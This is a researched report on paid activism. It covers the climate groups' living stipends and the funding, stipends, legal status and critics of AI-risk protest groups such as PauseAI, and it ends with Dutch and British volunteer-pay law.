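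*No Kings* (2026), by GenForward, a project that surveys young Americans, argues that the size of the protests contradicts the charge that protesters were paid, and that critics make the charge to discredit the protesters' warning about authoritarianism. The YouGov poll supports the first point, since 9 percent of adults said they had been to a No Kings protest in the past year. People may exaggerate, but even if the true figure was a tenth of that, about two million people took part. Paying each of them $20 would have cost around $40 million, and all of them would have had to keep the payments secret.

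This defence doesn't help a small group. Paying 30 people $20 each to stand outside a ministry would cost $600, which a single donor could easily afford. Small groups also depend more on seeming committed, since they can't impress anyone with their numbers. The accusation is therefore more plausible and more harmful against a small group than against a mass movement, even if it is equally false.

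### Does it help to deny or disclose?

No experiment appears to have tested whether a rebuttal undoes the damage done by accusing protesters of being paid. Chow and Levin came close by telling some people that nobody had interfered in the protest, but those people had not heard an accusation first.

A denial is probably more convincing when it comes from someone with no stake in the protest. In 2019 a Belgian minister said the intelligence services had told her that foreign powers were directing the school climate strikes. The services soon denied it. Few activists can count on such help, and their own word may carry little weight with people who already think they are lying.

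A group that pays some of its activists also has to be careful about what it denies. If an organiser tells a reporter that "nobody here gets paid" when a colleague receives a stipend, the story becomes about dishonesty rather than payment. It would be safer to say that three of the group's 200 members receive £300 a month, funded by members' subscriptions, and that nobody is paid for attending a protest.

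Disclosing payments early may help. Six recent experiments with 4,732 adults in the United States and Spain examined why people look down on good deeds that also benefit the person who does them. The results suggest that people react this way because the person seems to be claiming credit for a sacrifice she hasn't made. Being open about the costs and benefits prevented this reaction. An organiser might therefore do better to say that she left a job paying £2,500 a month and now lives on £1,200 than to avoid the subject, although nobody has tested this with activists.

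Disclosure has the disadvantage of telling people who might never have found out. Suppose that announcing a stipend lowers trust in a group by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but that trust would fall by 0.8 points if a newspaper discovered a hidden one. Judged on trust alone, disclosure would be better only if the chance of discovery were above 25 percent. These numbers are invented, and with real ones, either choice could turn out better.

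But the chance of discovery is easy to underestimate. Each recipient has friends, flatmates and perhaps a former partner who know about the stipend, and she may mention it herself in a podcast interview. If a group pays 20 people and each has a 2 percent chance of being the source of a story in a given year, the chance of at least one story is about 33 percent in one year and 55 percent over two. A group that pays people for several years should expect the public to find out.

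## What happened when climate activists' living stipends became public?

Since 2019, newspapers have reported payments to organisers at three climate groups known for disruptive protests: Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil in Britain, and Last Generation in Germany. These groups are the closest recent precedents for a campaign that pays some of its organisers while most activists work unpaid. Extinction Rebellion had disclosed its payments before the press covered them, and Just Stop Oil's main funder spoke openly about paying for staff. Last Generation published its accounts only after journalists had written about its payments.

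### Extinction Rebellion's living expenses

Extinction Rebellion launched in October 2018 and uses peaceful lawbreaking to demand faster action on climate change. In the summer before the launch, its coordinators approved *Volunteer living expenses* (2018), a policy that describes a "third way" between salaries and unpaid work. The coordinators thought that salaries turned activism into a career and let funders shape strategy, while unpaid work favoured people with private means and wore out those who also had to earn a living.

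Under the policy, people whose work the network urgently needed could ask for help with their bills. They suggested an amount, normally no more than £200 to £300 a week, for a short fixed period. Someone with children might ask for more, and someone who owned a house for less. £300 a week is about £1,300 a month, closer to subsistence pay than to a small stipend. The coordinators planned to publish names and amounts, and warned that a divide between "staff" and volunteers could kill the movement.

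On 13 October 2019, the Mail on Sunday named several people who received living stipends from Extinction Rebellion. The group was halfway through two weeks of protests in London, and HuffPost UK's *How Extinction Rebellion Is Funded* reports that police had made more than 1,200 arrests. Extinction Rebellion replied the same morning in *READ ALL ABOUT IT* (2019), saying that the payments depended on need, were "not a salary" and already appeared on its website.

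The newspaper had put payments to activists from March to June at £152,000. Extinction Rebellion said it had already published the correct figure, £72,449, which would pay about 17 people £250 a week over that period. The group also accused the owners of hostile newspapers of avoiding billions of pounds in tax. This may have pleased its supporters, but it gave doubtful readers no information about the payments.

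The Mail on Sunday also asked about tax. Extinction Rebellion said that it had taken professional advice, that most recipients owed nothing and that it expected no bill itself. By January 2022 the scheme was much more formal. Under Extinction Rebellion UK's *Cost of Living Support payments* (2022), payments needed written approval in advance, and most went through a payroll company, which could deduct tax. Recipients who counted as self-employed sent invoices instead. The group called these rules the minimum it needed to be fair and limit its risks. It didn't link them to the newspaper story, and any group that pays people every month might have needed similar rules.

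Extinction Rebellion kept the scheme after the story came out. Its website says that it pays nobody as "staff" and that 3 percent of its activists receive living expenses. In January 2023 it announced a pause in disruptive protest, and that April it helped bring thousands of people to Parliament for a peaceful demonstration. *Meet the Money Behind Disruptive Climate Protests*, a Bloomberg article by Woody, reports that the group still got most of its money from individual donors. Some people may have stopped giving because of the payments, but evidently enough others still gave.

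### Last Generation's employment contracts

Last Generation grew out of a 2021 hunger strike near the German parliament and became famous for activists gluing themselves to roads. In early January 2023, the newspaper Die Welt reported that some of its activists had jobs with a Berlin association called Wandelbündnis. The report caused a stir, according to *Bündnis mit Verschwörungsbeigabe* (Landwehr, 2023). The European Conservative, a magazine hostile to the group, repeated the German press's figures of about 30 part-time or full-time contracts paying €520 to €1,300 a month.

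Last Generation published a transparency report that month. The political scientist Marg writes in *Kurzstudie* (2024) that it did so only after press reports had fed suspicion that activists were earning money for blocking roads. The group reported about €900,000 in donations for 2022 and €535,000 in spending, and said that 41 people were receiving support for "education work". The sociologist Rucht notes in *Die Letzte Generation* (2023) that neither the report nor the group's interviews gave exact amounts for individuals.

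The source of the money was also unclear. Both researchers traced the payments mainly to the Climate Emergency Fund, a Californian foundation that supports disruptive climate groups. But according to Marg, the fund gave about €50,000 in 2022, through an initiative linked to Wandelbündnis. Split among 41 people, that is about €1,200 each, or less than one month at the top rate. Either the payments had only just begun or most of the money came from somewhere else.

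People also disagreed about what the payments were for. Last Generation said they were for education, while the magazine Focus described the offer as €1,300 for "full-time gluing". Both descriptions could seem fair if, for example, an activist was paid to give talks from Monday to Thursday and then blocked a road on Friday. The group could truthfully say that it paid only for the talks, and an opponent would still be right that a paid activist had blocked the road.

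Using an outside employer, Wandelbündnis, created another problem because Last Generation also had to answer for that association. Landwehr's article was largely about the association's links to esoteric groups and conspiracy theorists.

In April 2023 the far-right party AfD took up the payments in parliament. Hess, Baumann and colleagues asked the government, in *Zur Rolle ausländischer Gelder bei der Finanzierung von Klimaprotesten*, whether foreign money was distorting democratic competition and whether Germany needed a new transparency law. They complained that Last Generation could now afford "professional activists" and would not say how much the Climate Emergency Fund had given. They also accused it of hiding its finances behind a network of associations and companies, though they quoted the group's explanation that having many legal bodies would make it harder for the authorities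 to freeze its accounts.

The following month, police searched activists' homes across Germany on suspicion that Last Generation was a criminal organisation. They also froze its bank accounts, according to WNYC Studios' *The Powerful Think Tanks Portraying Climate Protest as Dangerous*. According to Marg, the investigation focused less on road blockades than on oil pipeline sabotage and the allegation that the group had used donations to commit crimes. The authorities had been monitoring activists since October 2022, three months before the reports about pay, so those reports can't have started the investigation.

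Last Generation's supporters continued the payments after they became public. By early 2024, a second initiative linked to Wandelbündnis said it was funding another 100 people so that they could cut their hours at work and campaign instead. Many such activists had given up jobs or degrees and faced fines and trials, and Marg feared that some would stay because they had nowhere else to go. If so, a payment could improve retention while leaving the activist worse off. Her concern is plausible, but she drew mainly on published sources and the group's own material, so she could not say how many people it applied to.

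In February 2025 the group reorganised into two successor groups. The encyclopedia article *Last Generation (climate movement)* says that Neue Generation added defending democracy to its aims, while Widerstandskollektiv concentrated on direct action. *An Update on the Letzte Generation* (Kalia, 2026) says that the original group almost disappeared from public view after 2024.

### Just Stop Oil and its American funder

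Just Stop Oil launched in February 2022 to demand an end to new oil and gas projects in Britain. Its main backer, the Climate Emergency Fund, had been open about its donors from the start. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported the fund's plan to support Extinction Rebellion and its first pledges, including $500,000 from Aileen Getty, an heir to the Getty oil fortune.

In April 2022, within a month of Just Stop Oil's first blockades, the fund's director, Margaret Klein Salamon, told the Guardian that it was the group's lead institutional funder. She said the fund paid for recruitment, training and core staff but not for anything illegal (Gayle, *Just Stop Oil's 'spring uprising' protests funded by US philanthropists*). She expected abuse and said the fund could take it if the activists could.

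That August, Buckley's New York Times article *These Groups Want Disruptive Climate Protests. Oil Heirs Are Funding Them* reported that the fund had given Just Stop Oil close to $1 million and helped to cover salaries for 40 organisers and activists. Even if the whole grant had gone on salaries, they would have averaged less than $25,000 each. Miranda Whelehan of Just Stop Oil said that people had been overworked and stressed until the money arrived. Salamon said that pay did not make activists less authentic, because they had already been working around the clock for nothing. Whelehan and Salamon both had an interest in defending the grant, but people who had worked unpaid for months were unlikely to have joined for the money.

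The fund also gave $100,000 to Scientist Rebellion, a group of protesting scientists, for organisers' and consultants' wages, travel and the hire of space. About 1,000 scientists then took part in the group's protests in 25 countries without pay. Oliver and Marwell would have recommended this split between paid organisers and unpaid protesters, since nobody could say that the fund had paid the scientists to protest.

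Most of the later controversy was about who gave the money. In October 2022, Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at the glass covering Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, and many news outlets reported that the oil heiress Aileen Getty had helped to found the group's funder. Conspiracy theories followed, according to The Art Newspaper (2022), and the fund replied that Getty had never worked in the fossil fuel industry. In June 2023, Sky News showed a banner about "Just Stop Oil's donations to Labour". Full Fact's *Labour has received around £1.5 million from a Just Stop Oil donor* explains that the money actually came from the company of Dale Vince, an energy businessman who had also given to Just Stop Oil.

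In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced it would stop active campaigning but would support its members in court and in prison. *Just Stop Oil*, another encyclopedia article, says that successive governments had responded to its tactics by creating or increasing criminal penalties. The group had also largely got what it asked for, an end to new North Sea oil licences, although it's hard to say how much credit it deserves.

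In 2026, Stanford Social Innovation Review reported that the Climate Emergency Fund was still giving about $4 million a year, somewhat less than the $5.2 million Woody reports for 2022. Getty had left the fund's board in 2023 because its focus on certain kinds of activism no longer matched her values. The fund had supplied about 90 percent of Just Stop Oil's money in the group's first year and half in its second, so for a time the group's staff depended on one foundation's continued approval.

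### Why these cases can't show what payment cost

Extinction Rebellion paused its disruptive protests, Last Generation split and Just Stop Oil stopped campaigning, all after their payments to activists became public. But their members were also blocking roads, interrupting sports events and going to prison. A driver who missed a hospital appointment because of a blockade had reason to dislike the protesters whether or not they were paid.

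The disruption also attracted reporters. The Mail on Sunday published its story during a protest that was already national news, and few newspapers would investigate the living stipends of an unknown group. The groups whose payments become public are therefore likely to be those that have already annoyed the most people.

The effect of the pay reports on Last Generation's membership is hard to separate from that of other events. Rucht estimates that the group grew from 30 to 50 activists in early 2022 to about 750 by the end of the year, just before the reports. Marg cites estimates of 700 to 1,000 for the summer of 2022 and thinks the number did not rise after that. If she is right, growth stopped about six months before the pay story. If Rucht is right, growth may have stopped around the time of the story, but that was also soon after a cyclist died in Berlin in October. A blockade had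 delayed a rescue vehicle on its way to her, which caused intense anger, although investigators later found that she would have died anyway. Both Rucht's and Marg's figures are rough because the group kept no list of members.

Donations don't settle the question either. In September 2023, eight months after the pay story, an appeal by one large donor raised €300,000 for Last Generation. So some wealthy supporters weren't put off, but they may have cared much less about the payments than the general public did.

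Politicians' criticism was often about tactics. In speeches quoted by ZDF, a German broadcaster, a Liberal asked whether care workers stuck in traffic would really come to favour climate protection, and a Green said Last Generation was doing the cause a disservice. An AfD member called it "climate terrorism". None of them mentioned pay in these remarks.

A poll could show how the payments affected public opinion only if it asked about them separately from the protests, and no pollster appears to have done so. Researchers have concentrated on tactics. A Berlin study from February 2023, cited by Hoeyng (2024), found that Last Generation's protests had neither helped nor harmed climate protection. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty ask a similar question about the British group in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*. Neither study shows how people would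 have felt about the same protests if every organiser had been a volunteer.

### Did it help to disclose the payments first?

Disclosing payments early did not prevent hostile coverage. In May 2023, more than a year after Salamon had discussed her grants with the Guardian, the Washington Examiner's *Hollywood and left-wing foundations behind climate charity quietly bankrolling extremist protest groups* presented the grants as revealed by documents. Woody, in a more sympathetic article, also wrote that the fund was "quietly financing" activists. Information can still make news long after it becomes public, because most people don't read a campaign's website or remember an interview from the year before.

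Early disclosure made it easier to reply. Extinction Rebellion could dispute the Mail on Sunday's total within hours, and readers could check its answer against figures the group had already published. Last Generation had to explain itself after the story broke, and it left out individual amounts, so its opponents could keep asking about them.

The cases don't show that the public trusted Extinction Rebellion more as a result. Three groups in two countries are too few to compare, and they don't divide clearly into open and secretive groups. Last Generation had named the Climate Emergency Fund in an interview before it published anything about its payments. Just Stop Oil's funder was open about paying for staff, but the press reports gave only a total for 40 people. The experiments on hidden sponsors are better evidence that secrecy does harm, though they tested more serious deceptions than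 an unpublished stipend.

Extinction Rebellion had planned to publish recipients' names, but by 2022 it was releasing only the non-personal part of their declarations. This protects recipients' privacy only until a newspaper finds their names. The people the Mail on Sunday named had to explain themselves afterwards, whereas recipients who agree to publication can warn their families and employers beforehand.

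## How are AI risk groups funded and staffed, and what do critics say?

AI risk groups run on far less money than the climate groups whose payments to activists made the news. PauseAI, legally based in the Netherlands, says it spent under $600,000 from its start in 2023 to mid-2026. Just Stop Oil received nearly $1 million from one American fund within about six months of its launch. PauseAI has funded a small executive team, conferences and support for groups in more than 15 countries, and it offers stipends to some of the people who run those groups.

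### What PauseAI's stipend is worth

PauseAI offers a stipend of €2,100 a year for an average of eight hours' work a week. It calls the recipients volunteers and says the stipend is not a salary, but expects it to cover their time as well as travel, flyers and events. It also says the law doesn't allow it to repay any further costs. A preview copy of PauseAI's website gives more detailed rules, which PauseAI may have changed before publishing them. These set the stipend at €175 a month for six months and require a monthly meeting with the organising director or the head of the national chapter.

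Eight hours a week is about 35 hours a month, so the stipend comes to about €5 an hour for someone who has no expenses. It falls quickly for anyone who does:

| Organiser's monthly costs | Left for her time | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €175 | €5.05 |
| €45 | €130 | €3.75 |
| €90 | €85 | €2.45 |
| €175 | €0 | €0 |

An organiser who cycles to meetings in Utrecht keeps nearly all of it. One who covers a rural region by train might keep half, and if her costs exceed €175 a month, she would be better off volunteering and having her group repay her expenses.

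PauseAI chose a flat sum partly for convenience. *Volunteer stipends*, a proposal written while PauseAI was first raising money for the scheme, points out that the payment is tax-free in the Netherlands and that handling receipts takes a lot of work. The stipend was also a way to direct organisers, since it gave them "some agreement" to live up to and let PauseAI set guidelines, such as attending check-ins and following the global strategy.

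In December 2025 PauseAI asked donors for €21,000 to fund at least ten stipends throughout 2026. It said that €175 a month enables someone who can spare a few hours at weekends to lead a chapter. That seems optimistic, because for someone who earns €14 an hour, the stipend replaces only twelve and a half hours of paid work a month, about a third of the time PauseAI expects from recipients. The rest has to come out of their free time. PauseAI also prefers applicants who have already contributed consistently, so stipend recipients would probably be more active than its other supporters even if the money made no difference.

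### What organisers agree to in return

The terms were more specific when the scheme began. PauseAI's 2024 appeal, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, sought enough money to pay 20 organisers for a year. Each would host at least six events, at least three of them "impact-focused", such as letter-writing, flyering or a protest. An organiser who did the minimum would receive €350 per event.

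PauseAI worried that controlling organisers too tightly might dampen their initiative, but that vetting them too little might let some misrepresent the risks of AI and put people off the cause. The preview rules for its stipends lean towards control. The global leadership decides who gets a stipend, need not spread the money evenly between chapters, and can stop paying someone whose work no longer fits its priorities.

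PauseAI would be taking a risk if it flatly denied paying protesters, because it offers money to organisers, and under the 2024 terms running a protest was one way to earn it.

PauseAI keeps stipends separate from its microgrants, which are typically under €2,000 and fund specific projects. Microgrants can't be used as pay for regular work. Recipients sign a letter setting out what they will deliver and report back within a month of finishing. A microgrant is easier to explain to a sceptical reporter than a stipend because PauseAI can point to the film or hall it paid for.

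### A paid centre and largely self-run chapters

PauseAI used to have a leadership team of around twenty people, and different members came to each meeting. In December 2025 it began replacing this team with a small paid executive team that answers to a board. The founder, Joep Meindertsma, now sits on the board, and Maxime Fournes is chief executive. Fournes worked in deep learning for about ten years and then campaigned full-time without pay for two years, which few people without savings could do. He spent most of that time building PauseAI France.

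The charter that PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March describes a federation. People in a town can start an informal local group once the national chapter or the organising director approves it. A chapter is more formal, with a core team and a record of sustained campaigns, and it gets more help from the centre in return for more responsibility. Chapters run most of their own work, but they all adopt the same values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict.

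PauseAI has several ways to enforce this. It can revoke the licence that lets a chapter use its name. Local groups pass regional media enquiries to their national chapter, and important requests go to the global communications director. In mid-2026 PauseAI was also taking ownership of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that it could withdraw them.

PauseAI France shows how little control stipends alone would give PauseAI's central organisation over its chapters. In the comments on the 2024 appeal, one person praised PauseAI's work overall but called PauseAI France's messages "very click-baity and somewhat misleading". Fournes was building that chapter without pay, so PauseAI could not have restrained him by threatening to end his stipend. It could now threaten to withdraw the chapter's name, but it would be unlikely to do so over a few exaggerated posts.

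PauseAI's national chapters are also becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own funds under a new model. PauseAI France has more than 100 paying members and employs its own staff. PauseAI UK's funding was less secure. Miller put its costs at about £100,000 a year, and the global organisation had paid all of them up to then but could continue its support only until the end of June 2026. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this meant the chapter had a month to find £25,000, a quarter of its annual costs.

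Independent funding gives a chapter some protection if the head office closes. It should also make staff more accountable to their own members, if Oliver's argument about sources of money is right. But a chapter that has just lost its subsidy may replace it with money from one wealthy local donor, which would leave its staff still dependent on a single funder.

### How close PauseAI came to running out

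In June 2026 PauseAI's leaders warned that their money would last only until October. They said PauseAI needed $300,000 a year to survive, enough to keep its executive team and two conferences. About $1 million would also pay for an operations director, two regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and losing a single grant would no longer force PauseAI to close. With $3.5 million, it could employ five regional organisers and give chapters roughly ten times as much money.

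It is not clear how much PauseAI had raised by October. The warning was part of a fundraising appeal, which gave PauseAI a reason to stress urgency, but the risk was real for anyone relying on a stipend. Someone who started a six-month stipend in June would have expected it to last until the end of November, after PauseAI thought its money would run out. One reader asked how PauseAI was explaining this to volunteers and chapter organisers who were giving it much of their time.

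Ten stipends cost about 8 percent of what PauseAI says it needs to survive, so ending them would save little. A bigger problem is that the people who approve the stipends, hold the monthly meetings and answer the press may lose their own jobs.

PauseAI has also depended heavily on a few donors. In 2024 it said that about 80 percent of its funding came from individuals. Records at Manifund, the website that hosted the stipend appeal, show that one gift of $85,500 made up about 91 percent of the $93,574 that PauseAI eventually withdrew. The donor had given $90,000 before fees, and said that any money left over from the stipends should pay for extra staff.

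This donor doesn't seem to have changed what PauseAI was asking for, and apparently chose the group because he already agreed with it. He wrote that he wanted a global moratorium on the most advanced AI and was disappointed that large funders concentrated on technical research. But a group that raises most of the money in an appeal from one person can lose that support if he changes his mind or his investments fall.

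According to Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI*, the Dutch foundation reported €715,000 (more than $800,000) in donations up to December 2025. This is consistent with spending under $600,000 if PauseAI still had money left in mid-2026, as its October deadline implies. The totals don't show how much went to salaries, stipends or chapters. PauseAI could answer most questions about its payments by publishing that breakdown and the number of stipends.

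### Two American groups with unpaid local leaders

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and accounts, and American citizens and residents can't receive PauseAI's stipend. Longterm Wiki, citing the group's tax return, puts its 2024 revenue at $288,319. Its local leaders are volunteers. In April 2025 PauseAI US was looking for people who knew about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week. A later advertisement, *Local Group Leader*, asks for five to fifteen hours and strong organising experience. It says the group is active in 20 American cities, where leaders recruit volunteers, lobby politicians, collect signatures and build relationships with journalists.

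A local leader in Chicago may therefore do unpaid the same work that a leader in Warsaw does for €175 a month. Comparing how long the two stay would not isolate the effect of the stipend, because PauseAI and PauseAI US differ in leadership, tactics and political setting, and PauseAI gives stipends to people it already expects to do well. Friendship may also do as much as a small stipend to keep people involved. In 2024, PauseAI US described protests as the core of its local social community.

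Their shared name creates a problem for both PauseAI and PauseAI US. When PauseAI asked for money in June 2026, it said its appeal did not concern PauseAI US. A reader replied that nobody could judge one organisation without understanding the other, and asked for more candour about how they had developed together. PauseAI promised to say more and admitted that having two similarly named organisations was confusing. A newspaper reader told that "PauseAI" pays its local leaders will probably not know that this is untrue in the United States.

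Humans in Control divides paid and unpaid work more clearly. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American presidential election. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. Humans in Control's paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who build their own teams on the snowflake model. The group wants people who can commit regular time, particularly students, parents and people in small towns.

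Paying some local leaders and not others caused trouble in Mississippi in the 1960s, and this arrangement avoids that. But it may also keep out people who need money to take part, even though the group is trying to reach beyond the usual activists. After less than a year, Humans in Control thought it was too early to say whether its volunteers would stay, take real responsibility and keep their teams going without close direction from staff.

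### Is grassroots work short of money?

In November 2026, Gates argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that funders had given grassroots groups very little compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates thought the chance to slow AI down would probably not last long, so money would be far more useful within weeks than within months. A chronic shortage of money could also make groups too cautious to act when they had an opportunity.

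Gates had run one of these groups and was asking for money for the field. The groups wrote most of the roundup's descriptions themselves, and nobody had independently checked them. By comparison, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a technical safety research group, was running on a $36 million grant from the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving. That is 60 times what PauseAI says it spent in three years.

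Funders may have good reasons for the gap in funding. They may doubt that protests change policy, or that a new organisation could spend much more money well. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbied for strict AI laws, had closed earlier, and a sympathetic account blamed the group's hiring mistakes and funders' preference for research over advocacy. Grassroots groups may struggle for the same mix of reasons. They also can't easily show what they could do with paid organisers until someone funds those positions.

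AI safety as a whole has money, even in politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, October 2026) reported that political action committees (PACs) backing AI safety had become a major source of money in American elections. Donations to these committees can pay for television advertisements, but they don't cover a local organiser's train fare. People who read about the millions spent on elections may easily assume that street protesters receive some of that money.

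### Is the protest manufactured?

On Friday 18 September 2026, protesters marched outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the race to build more powerful AI. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, published on the conservative American website Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) called them "a small but vocal contingent" and put "protests" in quotation marks.

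Eastman may have used "manufactured" to mean that campaigners were exaggerating the danger, a criticism of their argument that has nothing to do with pay. The word could also mean that a few organisers planned the event, which is true of nearly every march. The most damaging reading is that someone paid the marchers to come. Matching T-shirts suggest a budget, but they are not evidence that anyone paid the marchers. PauseAI's stipends could not explain an American turnout either, because its rules exclude Americans from receiving them.

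Good evidence that someone paid a crowd would be a job advertisement, a contract, a bank record or testimony from someone who was paid. An advertisement exposed the Swiss students who posed as concerned citizens in 2013. An accusation without such evidence is an insinuation, even if it sounds plausible.

PauseAI's leaders dispute that money creates movements like theirs. They argue that money can buy training, tools and local groups that help people engage with their representatives and persuade their friends, but it can't buy the engagement itself or their friends' trust. They also say they hold protests to show how many people care, and how seriously. Their position is close to Oliver and Marwell's view that a movement can pay its organisers but not its crowd.

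But when PauseAI appealed for stipends, it told donors that €175 a month would make a volunteer far more active, so by its own account money does buy some engagement. More accurately, a stipend buys time from people who already agree with the cause. Critics can fairly reply that donors still affect how large a movement looks, because more paid time means more events, leaflets and press releases.

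Some of PauseAI's methods also make it harder to see how much people care. One tool lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in less than a minute, and one international campaign produced thousands of emails in 14 countries. PauseAI argues that the number of messages matters more to politicians than the quality of the writing. An email that takes a minute is weaker evidence of commitment than an evening spent at a public meeting, though this isn't astroturfing, because the senders are real.

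### Influencers and political donors

Online campaigns draw similar suspicions. Team Human's pledge, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for international agreements to slow AI globally. It presents itself as led by popular video creators, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, with more than 300 million subscribers between them. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, delivers the signatures to politicians.

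The Center's role shows that the campaign has professional help, but neither that help nor the creators' fame is evidence that anyone paid the creators. The number of subscribers is weak evidence of support for the pledge, because someone who follows three of the channels counts three times and most people presumably subscribed for the science videos or comedy.

Creators who praise AI companies or attack their critics deserve the same benefit of the doubt. If an organisation on either side funds a creator, viewers need to know whether it paid for a specific message, gave the channel a general grant or only covered a flight to an event. Labelling sponsored videos lets viewers judge them for themselves.

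The best-documented money in the AI debate went to political committees. Leading the Future, which opposes much AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its official filings showed no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin. The initial donations show that people with a financial interest in AI paid for a campaign to influence elections, but not that they paid any particular critic of AI safety to write an article. A campaigner who suggests they did is using the same weak reasoning as someone who says every protester is paid.

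These committees are easier to examine than most campaign groups because American law requires them to name their donors, although a donor can be another organisation that doesn't name its own. Humans in Control consists of a charity, which can't support candidates, and a second non-profit that can do more political work. Neither kind of non-profit generally has to publish its donors' names, so outsiders have to trust such a group to describe its backers honestly.

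### Too close to the AI companies?

Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, that the AI safety movement depends too much on the industry it wants to restrain. Many of AI safety's donors and staff have come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead.

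AI safety funding has financial ties to AI companies. Stan reported in September that the next wave of funding, worth $40 billion a year, depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. In November, Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also had much of their wealth tied up in AI. Chen asked how likely AI companies were to lose 80 percent of their value within two years, and one person who replied thought the chance was probably above 10 percent.

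This creates a difficulty for a group that wants to stop the race. Suppose a donor holds $10 million of shares in an AI company and gives 1 percent of their value to activists each year, or $100,000. If the activists win a pause and the shares halve in value, next year's gift falls to $50,000. A donor who understands this and still gives shows some sincerity, because the campaign she funds could make her poorer. But she may also prefer groups whose demands would cost her less, and activists who hope for her money may soften their demands without being asked.

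Humans in Control accepts donations from people who work for companies developing the most advanced AI, but not from those companies' founders or top executives. This excludes the companies' decision-makers, whose names would look worst in news coverage. It does less to limit donors' financial interest in the companies, which depends on how many shares they own rather than their job titles. For example, an early engineer with $20 million of shares could give $1 million, while a newly hired top executive could give nothing.

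A limit on the group's total donations from AI company employees would deal with that more directly, but it might be expensive, since the group says it needs large gifts to pay its staff. Humans in Control also asks for small monthly donations to broaden its support. If these grew to cover the organisers' pay, the work could continue even if AI shares fell or one donor changed their mind.

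## How could an AI risk group design and test a stipend?

A hypothetical federation of AI risk groups is legally based in the Netherlands and has chapters in several countries. It pays ten organisers €175 a month each, on terms much like PauseAI's, and expects eight hours a week from each. The stipends cost 10 × €175 × 12 = €21,000 a year.

One of the ten, Sanne, spends €60 a month on trains to visit members in three towns. The federation doesn't repay this separately, so she keeps €115 for about 35 hours' work. That is €3.32 an hour, compared with €5.05 for a colleague who has no costs. If all ten had Sanne's costs, €7,200 of the €21,000 would go on travel. The federation could repay her fares on top of the stipend, but that might make the whole payment taxable.

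### When a stipend becomes a wage

Dutch law lets non-profits give volunteers a tax-free allowance without asking for receipts. The Staatscourant's *Bijstellingsregeling directe belastingen 2026* (2025), an order in the Dutch official gazette, sets the 2026 limits at €220 a month and €2,200 a year. Sanne's stipend and fares together come to €235 a month, which is over the monthly limit. If a flat allowance and repaid costs together exceed the limits, the whole sum can count as taxable income, according to the government's answer in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2023), a record of parliamentary answers.

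PauseAI tells recipients that it can't legally repay any further costs, but the law allows it to repay some. During a six-month stipend, the federation could repay €45 of Sanne's fares each month and stay within both limits, which would raise her rate to €4.62 an hour. If it paid her for a full calendar year, the annual limit would leave only €100 for extra costs, less than two months of train fares. It could instead drop the flat sum and repay everything she can prove she spent, without any limit, but she would then receive nothing for her time.

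Paying for time is the larger legal problem. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Vragen naar aanleiding van brief vergoeding vrijwilligerswerk* (2025), the state secretary for taxation, Eugène Heijnen, told parliament that the allowance is meant to cover costs. If a payment rewards effort, the volunteer scheme doesn't apply, and the recipient may be an employee. Heijnen acknowledged that organisations increasingly use the allowance as a reward, and the tax authorities ask for no proof of costs below the limits. But PauseAI openly describes its stipend as covering the recipient's time, which seems to conflict with the ministry's view.

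Renaming the stipend "expenses" would not be a good solution. If Sanne's colleague has no expenses, a reporter could fairly say that the federation was disguising pay.

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Working with volunteers* lists three signs that a volunteer has an employment contract. Nobody else can take the volunteer's place, the tax authorities regard the volunteer's fee as wages, and the organisation acts as an employer. Required hours and instructions from headquarters suggest the third. Employees are entitled to holiday, sick pay and the minimum wage, which is €14.99 an hour from July 2026 for people aged 21 and over, according to Government.nl. If ten organisers working eight hours a week were employees, they would cost about €62,400 a year before the employer's contributions, three times the stipend budget.

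Stipends for younger organisers need extra care. *Expense reimbursement for volunteers*, from Amsterdam's volunteer centre (VCA), gives a 2026 hourly limit of €5.75 for adults and €3.40 for people up to 20. An organisation that pays more has to show that it isn't paying a market wage. A full stipend for eight hours a week is below the adult limit but well above the younger one. The limits apply when the parties have agreed an hourly fee, so they may not cover a monthly stipend, but a group that recruits students should check. Students and others under 27 who receive benefits can also lose some of them if they accept a flat allowance.

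British law is stricter. Under the *National Minimum Wage Act 1998*, someone who works for a charity or voluntary organisation falls outside the minimum wage only if she is entitled to no money except for actual or reasonably estimated expenses. *Entitlement to National Minimum Wage*, guidance from the tax authority HMRC, warns that regular payments may show that a person is a worker even if she considers herself a volunteer. An unexpected one-off gift is usually safe.

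An organiser who is free to refuse tasks may still legally count as a worker. Mondaq's *When does a volunteer have workers rights* describes an employment appeal case in which people with no obligation to turn up could be workers, particularly because the organisation compensated them for their time.

Suppose a British chapter pays an activist £150 a month for eight hours a week, and a tribunal decides that she is a worker. At £12.71 an hour, the rate for people aged 21 and over in the UK government's *National Minimum Wage* (2025), the chapter should have paid her about £441 a month. After six months, it would owe her more than £1,700. The stipend would probably also be taxable, since LITRG, a British tax charity, says that payments for a volunteer's time nearly always count as income.

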